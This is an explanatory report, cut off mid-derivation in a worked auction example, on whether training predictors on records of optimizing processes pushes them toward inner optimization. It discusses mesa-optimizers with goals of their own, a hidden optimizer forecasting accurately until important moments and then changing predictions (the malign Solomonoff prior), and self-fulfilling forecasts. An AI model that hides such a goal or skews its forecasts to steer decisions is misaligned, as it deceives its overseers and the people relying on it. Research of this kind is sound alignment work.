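# Records of Optimizing Processes and Records of Inert Physical Processes: Which Push a Predictor toward Inner Optimization?

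## Predictors, inner optimizers and the two kinds of record

Engineers build large language models as predictors first. They take recorded text, hide what comes next, and train the model to guess it. Some of that text reports things that happened, as these two lines do:

> Coffee temperature, room at 20.0 °C. 14:00, 70.0 °C. 14:10, 60.0 °C. 14:20, 52.0 °C. 14:30, ___
>
> Lot 27, walnut writing desk. Four bidders. Opening bid £200. Sold for £___

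The coffee cools to 20 °C because it loses heat to the room, not because anything in it is trying to reach that temperature, and the thermometer records the cooling. The price of the desk comes from competition between bidders, who each weighed the desk against the money and would drop out once the price passed what the desk was worth to them.

Do records like the auction report, and only those, push a predictor toward running an optimization process inside itself? And how common are they in observational text, which reports what its author observed rather than made up or decided? Examples of observational text include the results section of a scientific paper and most of a news story. These questions come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An optimization process that nobody designed might pursue something else.

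### What training scores

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its task, as Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, describes it, is to "assign as much probability mass to the next token as possible". The usual measure of success is *log loss*:

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(\text{the token that actually came next})$$

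If the model gave the true next token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At 1/4 it is 2 bits, at 1/100 about 6.6 bits, and at full certainty zero. Overconfidence therefore raises the average loss. Suppose that in a certain type of situation the thermometer shows one reading 70% of the time and a neighbouring reading the other 30%. A model that reports exactly those odds averages 0.88 bits, the lowest average any predictor with the same information can achieve. A model that puts 99% on the likelier reading and 1% on the other averages 2.0 bits, because it loses about 6.6 bits whenever the less likely reading appears.

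Training lowers this loss by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, in whatever direction reduces the loss on the training text. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, so a model that memorized a table and a model that ran an elaborate simulation have the same loss if they output the same probabilities.

"Predictor" here means a model that has had only this training. Developers usually train predictors further to turn them into chat assistants or agents, and this adds other pressures.

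### Optimizing and inert processes

Bidders select, as do chess engines, which compare moves and play the one they evaluate highest, and natural selection, which keeps the variants that leave more offspring. Most people would agree that these processes select and that cooling coffee does not, but an explicit rule for telling them apart is hard to defend, because physicists describe many lifeless processes as minimizing something.

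A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom, where its potential energy is lowest. Wright, in *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization*, accounts for this by saying that balls "seek a state of optimal potential energy". Light is a stranger case. A ray that passes from air into water bends at the surface, and Pierre de Fermat worked out in 1657 that the bent path is the quickest one available. Bhatia, writing in the magazine *Nautilus*, retells the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard, who runs faster than she swims and so covers extra distance on the sand before entering the water. The lifeguard picks her route. Does the light pick its route? Claude Clerselier, a leading expert on optics at the time, objected that Fermat's principle would credit nature with knowledge, when nature acts "without foreknowledge, without choice". And Snell's law, which gives the angle of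 the bend from the two materials and the angle at which the ray arrives, predicts the same path with no comparison of routes anywhere in it. (Feynman was less dismissive. To the question of whether light checks the nearby paths against each other, his answer was "yes, it does, in a way". In the quantum theory he had in mind, though, the contributions of neighbouring paths add up or cancel. No step ranks the paths and keeps the best.)

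*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) counts the ball as an optimizing system. Its definition covers any system that tends toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, and keeps doing so when disturbed. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. The coffee is harder to classify. It tends toward room temperature from almost any starting point, and adding a splash of hot water only delays it. One could argue that the target isn't small, because nearly all the ways of spreading heat between cup and room amount to "room temperature". Flint uses similar reasoning to exclude the universe as a whole, which drifts toward disorder. That may be right, but a definition that requires statistical mechanics to classify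 a cup of coffee is not much help for sorting training text.

Definitions based on effects have other problems. Filan points out in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that a bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle than no cap would, and that a working liver keeps its owner's bank balance far higher than a missing one would. Yet it seems wrong to call the cap an optimizer of water retention, or the liver an optimizer of income. Filan would rather define optimization by the algorithm a system runs, but in a later review of the essay knew of no developed definition of that kind. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, also reports that no formal definition has gained acceptance.

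"Optimization" also covers two different activities, which Demski (2019) distinguishes in *Selection vs Control*. Selection tries many explicit options, gets feedback on each, and keeps a good one. Control steers along the single path it actually takes, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does, often with no internal search. A chess program does both, because it searches through many possible moves to play a single game.

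So any line between optimizing and inert processes is partly a choice, and the definitions used from here on are close to Demski's selection. An **optimizing process** selects among possibilities by how well they score on some criterion. An **inert process** follows its dynamics without selecting for any outcome. Bidders, chess engines and natural selection are optimizing. Cooling, random walks, rolling balls and refracted light are inert, even if a physicist can show that they minimize some quantity. Thermostats and plants are borderline cases, but little depends on how they are classified.

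In doubtful cases, a rough check adapted from what Flint calls *retargetability* is to ask whether someone could change the criterion, leave the rest of the machinery alone, and get a process that works about as well toward a different end. Livestock breeders do this when they start selecting for milk instead of meat. A ball rolling in a valley fails the check because nobody can redirect it without reshaping the valley.

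### Three forms of inner optimizer

Gradient descent is an optimizing process, since it selects weights by their loss. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if the model that gradient descent finds is also an optimizer. They use "optimizer" to mean a system that internally searches possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective the system itself represents. They call the training procedure the *base optimizer* and the optimizer it produces a *mesa-optimizer*, after a Greek word for "below". The programmers write the base objective, which for a predictor is log loss, but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion the trained model's search happens to use. Like Filan, they treat being an optimizer as a fact about a system's internal workings, which its behaviour need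 not reveal, and they concede that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition.

In this report, an **inner optimizer** is a search or optimization procedure that training has produced inside a model. This loose definition covers three rather different things, and it is easy to argue for one and then draw a conclusion about another.

*Inner estimation* is the mildest. The model fits parameters to its context in order to predict better. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, give a precise version. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be a series of observations, and let $\Phi$ be a rule that turns each one into a forecast of the next. After seeing $t$ observations, the model looks for the $\Phi$ that makes this sum small:

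$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

The sum is the total squared error the rule would have made on the sequence so far. The model then applies the fitted rule to the latest observation. For the coffee, with temperatures measured from room temperature, $\Phi$ would be a single number, the share of the excess heat that remains after each ten minutes. The trained weights stay fixed. $\Phi$ exists only in the values the network computes while it processes this sequence, and the next sequence gets a new one. Von Oswald and colleagues call such a procedure a mesa-optimizer. It counts as one here because it chooses among possibilities by a score, though a strict reader might not use the name for something so close to fitting a line through points.

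In *modelled search*, the model works out what some other optimizer would choose, in order to predict it. To forecast a strong chess player's next move, a model could compare candidate moves and look several replies ahead, much as the player does. Winning the game is the player's criterion, and the model uses the result of the search only to set its probabilities. If the context suggests a weak player, the model should predict a blunder. The alternative to modelled search is a *shortcut*, which is a formula, rating or statistical regularity that predicts an optimizer's result without repeating its search. For example, the estimate in an auction catalogue gives someone who knows nothing about the bidders a decent guess at the price of a desk.

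In the last form, *a goal of its own*, the model chooses its outputs for their effect on something other than predictive accuracy. Suppose bidders read the model's price forecasts before the sale. The model would have a goal of its own if it raised its forecasts because high forecasts lead to high prices, even though this made them less accurate.

Inner optimization is directly an alignment worry only when the model has a goal of its own. Inner estimation uses forecasting error as its criterion, which training also penalizes, and when it goes wrong the result is a bad forecast. Modelled search involves somebody else's criterion, but the output is still a forecast. A model with its own goal may competently pursue an objective that agrees with the intended one during training but differs from it later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to reach the doors in a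 set of mazes where every door happens to be red. Training can't distinguish "go to doors" from "go to red things", so in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate capably to a red object instead of a door.

Modelled search matters for alignment because it might be a step toward inner optimization. A network that can predict a good chess player by searching already contains machinery that takes a criterion and returns choices that satisfy it. Hubinger and colleagues, writing about the prediction of humans, suggest that such a system is probably capable of "reusing that same machinery to do optimization itself". The criterion and the use of the result would have to change. Whether training would ever favour that change is disputed.

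### Outcomes, behaviour and learning

Records of optimizing processes differ in how much of the process they contain. An **outcome record** gives only the result, such as "Sold for £640" or the name of the player who won the match. A **behaviour record** lists the steps the optimizer took, such as the moves of a chess game or the turns of a delivery driver's route. A **learning history** covers an optimizer's many attempts as it improves.

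Learning histories are the least familiar of these. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example. One of its tasks puts a simulated agent in a dark room, a nine-by-nine grid where it can observe its own position but not the goal square. The agent receives a reward when it reaches the goal. Each attempt lasts 20 steps, and the agent then starts again from the centre. A learning algorithm controls the agent, and the log records every observation, action and reward, from the earliest attempts, before the algorithm has learned where the goal is, to the late ones, after it has. A sequence model then trains on such logs by predicting each action from everything before it, with log loss as the objective.

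Laskin and colleagues contrast these logs with *expert trajectories*, which are behaviour records because they show only the finished skill. The difference also depends on how much of the log the model's context covers. If it covers only one attempt, it leaves out the improvement across attempts, and the log is in effect a behaviour record.

### Looking inside a network

A shortcut and a search can produce the same forecast, so the forecasts alone often can't show which one a model used. Researchers therefore examine the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes at each layer. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small separate model that learns to predict some property from the activations, often using only a weighted sum. A researcher might probe a coffee predictor for the cooling rate, or a chess predictor for a move the player has not yet made. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)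 explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. The probe may be using something that merely correlates with the property, or, if it is powerful enough, it may be doing the computation itself. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *Causal intervention* tests for use by altering the activations and observing the output. One version erases the direction in which a probe found the property. If performance drops, this suggests that the network relied on the property, but the absence of a drop proves little, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *Activation patching* takes activations from one input and inserts them while the network processes another. If a chess predictor receives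 the activations that encode a different planned move and its forecast shifts to match, the network uses what those activations encode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in an image and found that what a probe can read may differ from what the network uses. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, yet patching those parts did not affect the answer. Patching them in the middle layers did change the answer, even though the count was hard to read there.

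*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't reveal whether a component's effect would be the same after another component had changed. This matters for detecting search, which takes several parts working jointly: candidates, scores for them, and a comparison that depends on all the scores at once. An experimenter who patches these parts one at a time could establish that a network uses some quantity a search would need, and still not know whether the network searches.

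## Theoretical arguments for and against the claim

The case for the claim starts from text, moves to the processes behind the text, and ends inside the model:

1. Text reflects the processes that produced it and the events it reports, so better prediction takes a better model of those processes.
2. Some of those processes are optimizers.
3. Predicting an optimizer well takes machinery for optimization.
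4. A model that has this machinery can reuse it for optimization of its own.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends the step from text to the processes that produce it. Hubinger and colleagues make the rest of the argument in a passage on "human modeling" in their paper on mesa-optimizers. Few people would dispute that optimizers produce some text or the events it describes, since humans write most text and the news often reports on auctions, elections and matches. The other three premises are all contestable.

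Even if all four hold, they establish that records of optimizing processes push a predictor toward inner optimization, but the word "only" in the claim also requires that records of inert processes exert no such push. Hubinger and colleagues come close to this second point when they write that tasks which don't benefit from modelling humans "seem less likely to produce mesa-optimizers" than tasks which do. But "less likely" allows for other causes, and they name some. They also point out that a model of humans may help wherever humans generated the training data. That would include much of the writing about cooling coffee, because a person chose to take the temperature every ten minutes and decided when to stop.

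### From text to the processes behind it

Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the writers. He credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the underlying idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". The gap in difficulty between writing text and predicting it is especially wide when the text reports observations. A chemist writing a results section has already seen the results, and a reporter can find out who won an election, but the predictor has to do without that knowledge. For some news stories, perhaps no human would be smart enough to predict what happened next.

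Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each row gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the row "8633, 89, 97" could pick two primes and multiply them, but a predictor that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. A model that can't factor, and has learned only that the smaller prime comes first, might spread its probability evenly over the 24 primes below the square root of 8633. Its loss on the first factor would then be log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. A model that tries divisors until one fits would have almost no loss there.

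This example is awkward for the claim because searching helps the predictor, even though whoever wrote the row only had to multiply. Trying divisors is a search with a criterion, and it is closest to inner estimation, since it looks for hidden numbers that account for what the predictor has read. Searching helps because the row gives the product before the primes. If the primes came first, the predictor would only have to multiply too.

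Tom Shlomi makes a more general version of this point in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. Texts often report an outcome before the events that led to it. If chess records name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could produce superhuman play when a user writes "white wins" at the top. If texts list the outputs of logic circuits before the inputs, predicting them perfectly would require the ability to solve an enormous class of hard search problems. Shlomi thinks real training will almost certainly fall short of that. Training would still reward this ability, even though a logic circuit is not an optimizer.

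A network won't necessarily learn a skill just because the skill would lower its loss. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who replied under the same post, makes this argument while agreeing that predicting the internet has no ceiling at human intelligence. People would gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn very little about human minds from this. Kulveit describes the real task as "a problem of cognitive economy", in which a system with limited resources has to use them where they reduce prediction error most.

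In the factoring example with four-digit products, if one token in a million belongs to the first factor of such a row, a perfect factoring routine lowers the average loss by only 0.0000046 bits per token. A slightly better rule for commas that saved a thousandth of a bit per token would reduce the loss about 200 times as much. For products of several hundred digits, the routine would also need a method that no mathematician has published.

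In a comment on the difficulty of prediction, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. Perfect play requires breaking RSA. A program that wins a third of its games has not broken RSA, and the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by it.

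The premise that text reflects the processes behind it correctly identifies where a predictor can still reduce its loss, but it is a much weaker guide to what any particular network contains. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues take a middle position in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They think a capable language model has to model the world as well as a text's author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. But they expect diminishing returns, so the model would represent a writer's immediate environment in some detail and more distant things only roughly. An auction that a newspaper mentions in one sentence may well be represented only roughly.

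### Does predicting an optimizer take optimization?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that humans matter because they often act as optimizers, so reasoning about them probably involves reasoning about optimization. They suggest that predicting human behaviour might require running something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses a similar idea. It lists nine things that a language model might be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. It then excludes the loose collection of heuristics, at least for models of human ability or better, arguing that "predicting agents like humans should require some degree of optimization". That is plausible, but the paper gives no further argument for it.

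Yudkowsky's post strongly supports the first premise but gives a reason to doubt the stronger version of this one. A person who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does not think like a flint handaxe. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky says, it would be surprising if models trained to predict humans ended up thinking the way humans do. If so, a predictor could forecast human choices without anything resembling human motives, though it might still search in some unfamiliar way. The argument therefore counts against "something like human judgment" but not against "some degree of optimization".

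Shortcuts threaten the claim more directly. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a model that searches. A model that predicts expert tic-tac-toe players could use those same rules, even if the players chose every move by looking ahead. Chess, Go and shogi, however, have far too many positions for a short list of rules to cover. In 2019 the best programs for those games combined learned heuristics with a handwritten search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without the handwritten search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The pressure on a predictor to learn search therefore depends on whether there is a simpler way to reach the optimizer's answer, which varies from one optimizer to the next.

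The push toward inner optimization also varies within a single optimizer. Kulveit divides human errors into systematic and random ones. If a chess player regularly overlooks long diagonal bishop moves, the simplest way to predict the resulting blunders may be to run the player's own faulty procedure. If the player's hand slips, no practical amount of modelling would have revealed it, and the predictor does best by assigning a small probability to slips. Kulveit's reply therefore counts against modelled search less than it first appears to, because imitating the process is sometimes the simplest way to predict its output.

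Another question is where the search would happen. Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to predict what a human would say" or *via* predicting it. Suppose a news story breaks off before the outcome. A user could ask the model for the outcome directly, or ask it to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the outcome and then use that person's conclusion. If the written-out reasoning gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans have put into words. Christiano thought in 2023 that each method was better in some ways, since models pick up a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, while human steps are useful for most economically valuable tasks.

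The difference between behaviour records and outcome records matters because a series of written steps can add up to a search even if no single step is one. Someone who compares three chess moves on paper leaves a behaviour record, and a model trained on many such records can continue them line by line. The comparison then happens in the text, and each line may require only competent imitation. An outcome record, such as a final score, has no steps to copy, so any search the model does to predict it has to happen inside the network. Christiano agrees that a near-perfect predictor would do its thinking in order to predict and would have almost no use for copied steps. But he also expected AI to transform the world long before anyone trained such a predictor, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

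### Containing an optimizer and being one

Suppose a chess predictor searches for moves that score well. That search seems to fit the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues use, but they apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network, not to a subagent inside it. They define a mesa-objective as the criterion by which a model selects its own outputs. The predictor outputs probabilities, and it doesn't choose them to help win the game. So it contains an optimizer but isn't one itself, or at least isn't one whose objective is to win.

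By that standard, modelling a chess player's search doesn't by itself make the predictor a mesa-optimizer with the player's objective. The argument in the "human modeling" passage also relies on premise 4, that the model can reuse the machinery. But a model may be able to reuse the machinery without doing so, just as a calculator company could use its machinery to make watches but usually has no reason to.

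*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the most detailed account of when gradient descent might favor a goal other than the intended one, and its arguments mostly count against this happening in a pure predictor. A predictor that already has a good model of the world needs very little extra information to specify prediction as its goal, so a substitute could be only slightly simpler. "Satisfy human preferences" would take many more bits to specify, so a substitute for that goal might be much simpler. Training also penalizes a different goal if it makes the forecasts worse. To avoid that penalty, the model would have to forecast well as a means to some later end, which requires it to have a goal beyond the current prediction and to recognize that it is in training. Next-token training doesn't directly reward having such a goal.

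The same paper still treats reuse as a serious possibility. People make long-term plans, so a model that predicts people well should have the machinery for long-term planning, even if by default it uses that machinery only for the next forecast. Gradient descent might then repurpose the machinery relatively easily. According to the paper, this is most likely once developers switch from training for prediction to rewarding the model for, say, being helpful. At first such a model might predict what a very helpful person would write. But it no longer needs to predict anyone else, so gradient descent could gradually remove everything except the helpful person's planning, leaving a planner whose plans are the model's own. If this account is correct, records of optimizers lead the model to develop planning machinery during prediction training, and a later stage of training turns the model into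 an inner optimizer.

People can still use a pure predictor to get things done. Someone who wants a proof can give the model the opening of a paper by an excellent mathematician and let it predict the rest. The target comes from the context, so a different opening changes it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* bases its whole safety proposal on this approach, using predictors to forecast the work of trustworthy humans.

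One concern in the paper is that a pure predictor's forecasts can affect what they forecast. Suppose a model predicts that a share price will fall, investors read the prediction and sell, and the price falls. A model that took its own influence into account could look for self-fulfilling predictions. Training on historical data neither rewards nor penalizes this, because the model's forecasts never influenced the recorded prices. The distinction between optimizing and inert processes matters here because investors and bidders read forecasts and respond to them, whereas coffee cools the same way whatever anyone has predicted, unless someone acts on the prediction. But this difference arises only after training, when people start to act on the model's forecasts.

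### Search as a response to variety

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for inner optimization that does not depend on the data containing humans or any other optimizer. Good outputs are rare among possible outputs, so some process has to find them. Training can do this in advance by tuning heuristics, or the trained model can do it by searching when it runs.

They measure the work in bits, where one bit of optimization halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend. The environment contains $N$ different situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Giving the model the ability to do $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$ bits of training. The rest of the budget goes into direct tuning, which training has to divide among the $N$ situations. The search needs no dividing, because the model can direct all of it at whichever situation it is facing. Each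 situation therefore gets a total of

$$T(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this largest, without spending more than $P$.

The paper leaves $f$ unspecified. Suppose $f(x) = x^2$, so that each additional bit of search ability uses more of the budget than the last, and let the budget be $P = 100$. The slope of $T$ is $1 - 2x/N$, which is zero at $x = N/2$. The budget runs out at $x = 10$.

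| Situations, N | Best amount of search, x | Tuning per situation | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two situations, search adds half a bit to a total of 50 bits, which hardly seems worthwhile. With twenty, it doubles the total, and training uses its entire budget to develop the ability to search.

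The result assumes that a little search takes few bits. Hubinger and colleagues raise a problem with this assumption elsewhere in the paper. Gradient descent moves in small steps that each have to help, and a search algorithm may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place. We can represent this by adding a fixed 50 bits to the $x^2$ that search requires. At $N = 10$ the best total with search then falls to 7.5, below the 10 that tuning alone achieves, so a search never develops. At $N = 20$ search still gives the higher total, about 7.1 against 5, so variety has to pass a threshold before it has any effect.

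The formula has no term for where the data came from; $N$ measures how varied the situations are. Ten thousand temperature logs from different cups in different rooms vary a lot, though no optimizer produced them. A million copies of one game between two chess engines come from two powerful optimizers, but $N$ is 1 because a model can memorize the moves. If the formula is even roughly right, the claim should be about how varied the data is, not whether an optimizer produced it.

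The formula may be only very roughly right. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they had mainly reinforcement learning in mind, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. The cups of coffee also don't need completely different policies. They all obey the same law with different constants, so tuning that helps with one cup helps with the rest. But training can't supply the cooling rate of a cup that wasn't in the training data, so the model has to estimate it from the first few readings. This inner estimation is the form of inner optimization that training on varied records of inert processes most clearly rewards. The formula gives no reason to expect modelled search from such records, let alone a goal of the model's own.

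A bias toward simplicity can favour search even when the training tasks have no variety. In an example from the same paper, training uses a single very long maze. A list of every turn would take up a lot of space in the model, while a general method for solving mazes is short. A training process with a strong bias toward short descriptions might therefore produce a model that can solve any maze, although it has seen only one. A bias toward speed has the opposite effect, because it favours heuristics worked out in advance. Both pressures apply to transformers, which have limited room in their weights and a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. Neither pressure depends on whether an optimizer built the maze.

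### Agents in the universal prior

A stranger argument concludes that data of any kind, however inert, could bring in optimizers with goals of their own. It concerns an idealized predictor, *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computer program that could have output the data so far. A program $p$ with a length of $\ell(p)$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string $s$ is then proportional to

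$$M(s) = \sum_{p \text{ outputs } s} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

After the data 0101, the predictor compares $M(01010)$ with $M(01011)$ to get the odds for the next digit. This weighting is the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. No computer can calculate it exactly. It also doesn't depend on running time, so a short program that needs trillions of years to produce its output keeps its full weight.

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that agents inside some of the programs in the universal prior would come to influence its predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the reasoning in detail. Suppose the data are whatever a certain person types. One program that outputs them simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off the keystrokes. Another simulates a different universe with simpler laws. Life evolves there,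 and some of its descendants work out that their world is a short program and so carries weight in predictions made elsewhere. They simulate our universe, find the person at the keyboard, and write the keystrokes where a short program would be likely to read them. They keep their forecasts correct until a prediction will inform an important decision, and then they change that prediction.

Short programs can produce elaborate events, so this way of predicting typing may be simpler than it sounds. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with agents in it. The low end comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules. It would take about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction about which cell to read. By comparison, the observations that lead up to an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information,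 and any program that reproduces them has to account for all of it. The agents can also concentrate on predictors whose version of the prior favours their universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would use such a version. Ignoring the others would then multiply the agents' weight by a million to a billion, equivalent to shortening their program by 20 to 30 bits.

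The argument applies whether or not the data is about a person, since agents who can simulate a typist can also simulate a cup of coffee. It does depend on how people use the predictions, because the agents have an obvious motive to interfere only when the predictions affect something important. For unimportant predictions, Xu suggests only that some agents might enjoy predicting well, and presents this as speculation. If the argument succeeds, the records to worry about are the ones that inform big decisions, which would include a reactor's temperature log.

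One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malicious must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program contains the laws of a universe whose inhabitants devise the plan, so it needs no extra instruction for the change of behaviour.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, makes a more damaging objection. The agents live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the universal prior any more than we can. At best they can study a practical approximation. But anyone who builds a practical predictor wants answers in a reasonable time, so the approximation will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. The approximation would therefore give the agents' program too little weight for them to influence its predictions, even though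 they could influence those of the universal prior.

A reply under the post argues that influence takes less understanding than this. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and use that guess to gain influence, without building a copy of the government. The reply concedes that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time would not have this problem, because no agent inside it could predict better with the same computing time. Its author worries that real algorithms fall well short of that, and so may come across more efficient predictors internally.

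The most recent extended treatment, Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), moves from rejecting the argument to finding it "isn't obviously logically flawed". Wyeth's view changed because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, its observations could have come from the middle of a star. A hypothesis must therefore explain why they come from the position of a decision-maker, and a universe full of agents who are interested in decision-makers provides a simple explanation. Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the other universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power and inhabitants who want to use it to influence strangers. The hypothesis also loses weight with every important moment at which nobody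 interferes. *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025, including "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

It is unclear how much of this applies to a trained network. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano makes roughly the same argument about neural networks, and a review beneath that essay argues that any sufficiently powerful predictor is at risk if it favours simple explanations of its own observations. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the argument depends little on the details of Solomonoff induction. However, training a network differs greatly from Solomonoff induction. Gradient descent adjusts one network in small steps rather than weighing every possible program, and a network with a fixed number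 of layers can't run enough steps to simulate the evolution of a civilization before predicting the next temperature.

A more modest version of the argument applies to real networks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a predictor facing a hard problem might search internally over algorithms and could find one with aims of its own. Nothing in a pure predictor's objective would rule out using that algorithm, provided it forecast well. The hard problem could concern turbulence as easily as auctions. The argument requires a network that can search over algorithms, which takes far more capability than fitting a cooling rate.

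Commenters under Wyeth's post disagree about whether good forecasting would protect against such a find. One favours a computable form of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Over all the data, its total log loss exceeds that of any program $P^*$ in the set by at most about $K(P^*)$ bits, the length of the shortest way to write $P^*$. The commenter sees this bound as a reason to trust the predictor. Another replies that the bound limits the total error but not its timing, so a program with goals could forecast perfectly for any length of time and make its errors only at the moments that mattered. If $K(P^*)$ is 1,000 bits, the bound allows about 50 occasions on which the predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance to an event that $P^*$ was sure would happen and that does happen.

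## Worked forecasts: a thermometer, an auction, a tournament and an evolved trait

A search is useful in a network only if nothing that takes less computation gives the same forecast, so this section looks at how much computation four forecasts take. They concern a cup of tea, a desk at auction, a chess match and the sex ratio of an insect. The tea is inert, but optimizing processes produce the other three results, so if the claim is right, forecasting them should take a different kind of computation.

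### A cup of tea

A thermometer in a cup of tea reads 90 °C in a room at 20 °C. Ten minutes later it reads 60 °C. What will it read after twenty minutes?

By Newton's law of cooling, a body loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and that of its surroundings. The excess over room temperature therefore shrinks by the same factor in every ten minutes. It went from 70 degrees to 40, a factor of 4/7, so

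$$T(20) = 20 + 40 \times \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 42.9\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

The formula takes a few steps of arithmetic and is already a shortcut, since it ignores the individual molecules in a cup of tea, of which there are roughly 10²⁵. It is slightly wrong for real tea because the warm air rising off a cup moves faster when the cup is hotter, so the factor changes as the tea cools. A predictor with enough temperature logs could learn to correct for this.

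The forecast gets harder if the log leaves out the room temperature. Three evenly spaced readings are then enough to recover it:

$$T_{\text{room}} = \frac{T_1 T_3 - T_2^2}{T_1 + T_3 - 2T_2}$$

For readings of 90, 60 and 42.857 °C, this gives a room temperature of 20 °C. But if the thermometer shows only whole degrees, a third reading of 43 gives 20.8 °C and a reading of 42 gives 15 °C. A one-degree error in the tea's temperature therefore changes the room estimate by almost six degrees. A predictor does much better if it fits the curve to many readings, which is inner estimation.

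Even the fitting may not involve much that looks like optimization. When the room temperature is known, let $x_t$ be the excess at reading $t$. The factor that minimizes the squared error in von Oswald and colleagues' definition is then

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum x_{t'}\, x_{t'+1}}{\sum x_{t'}^2}$$

A network could compute the two sums and divide, or it could start with a guess and improve it over several layers. Both methods produce the $\Phi$ that scores best, but only the second computes it in a way that resembles a search.

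### A desk at auction

Four people bid for the walnut desk. Suppose each independently values it at between £0 and £1,000, with every value in that range equally likely. We rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write $n$ for the number of bidders.

In an open auction with rising bids, a bidder can do no better than stay in until the price reaches what the desk is worth to them. The bidding stops when the second-keenest bidder drops out, so the price is the second-highest value. (Economists call this a *second-price* auction, along with the sealed-bid version in which the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid.) Four random values cut the interval from 0 to 1 into five gaps, which all have the same average length, 1/5. The second-highest value lies two gaps below the top, at 3/5 on average. For $n$ bidders,

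$$E[\text{price}] = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

In a *first-price* auction the bidders submit sealed bids, and the winner pays what they bid. Now strategy matters. Someone who bids the desk's full value makes no profit by winning, and someone who bids much less will probably lose. Suppose all the rivals bid some fraction $\beta$ of their values. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ wins if all $n-1$ rivals have values below $b/\beta$, so the expected gain is

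$$(v - b)\left(\frac{b}{\beta}\right)^{n-1}$$

This is largest at $b = \frac{n-1}{n}v$. If everyone bids that fraction of their value, nobody can gain by doing something else. With four bidders, each bids three quarters of their value. The highest of $n$ values averages $n/(n+1)$, so

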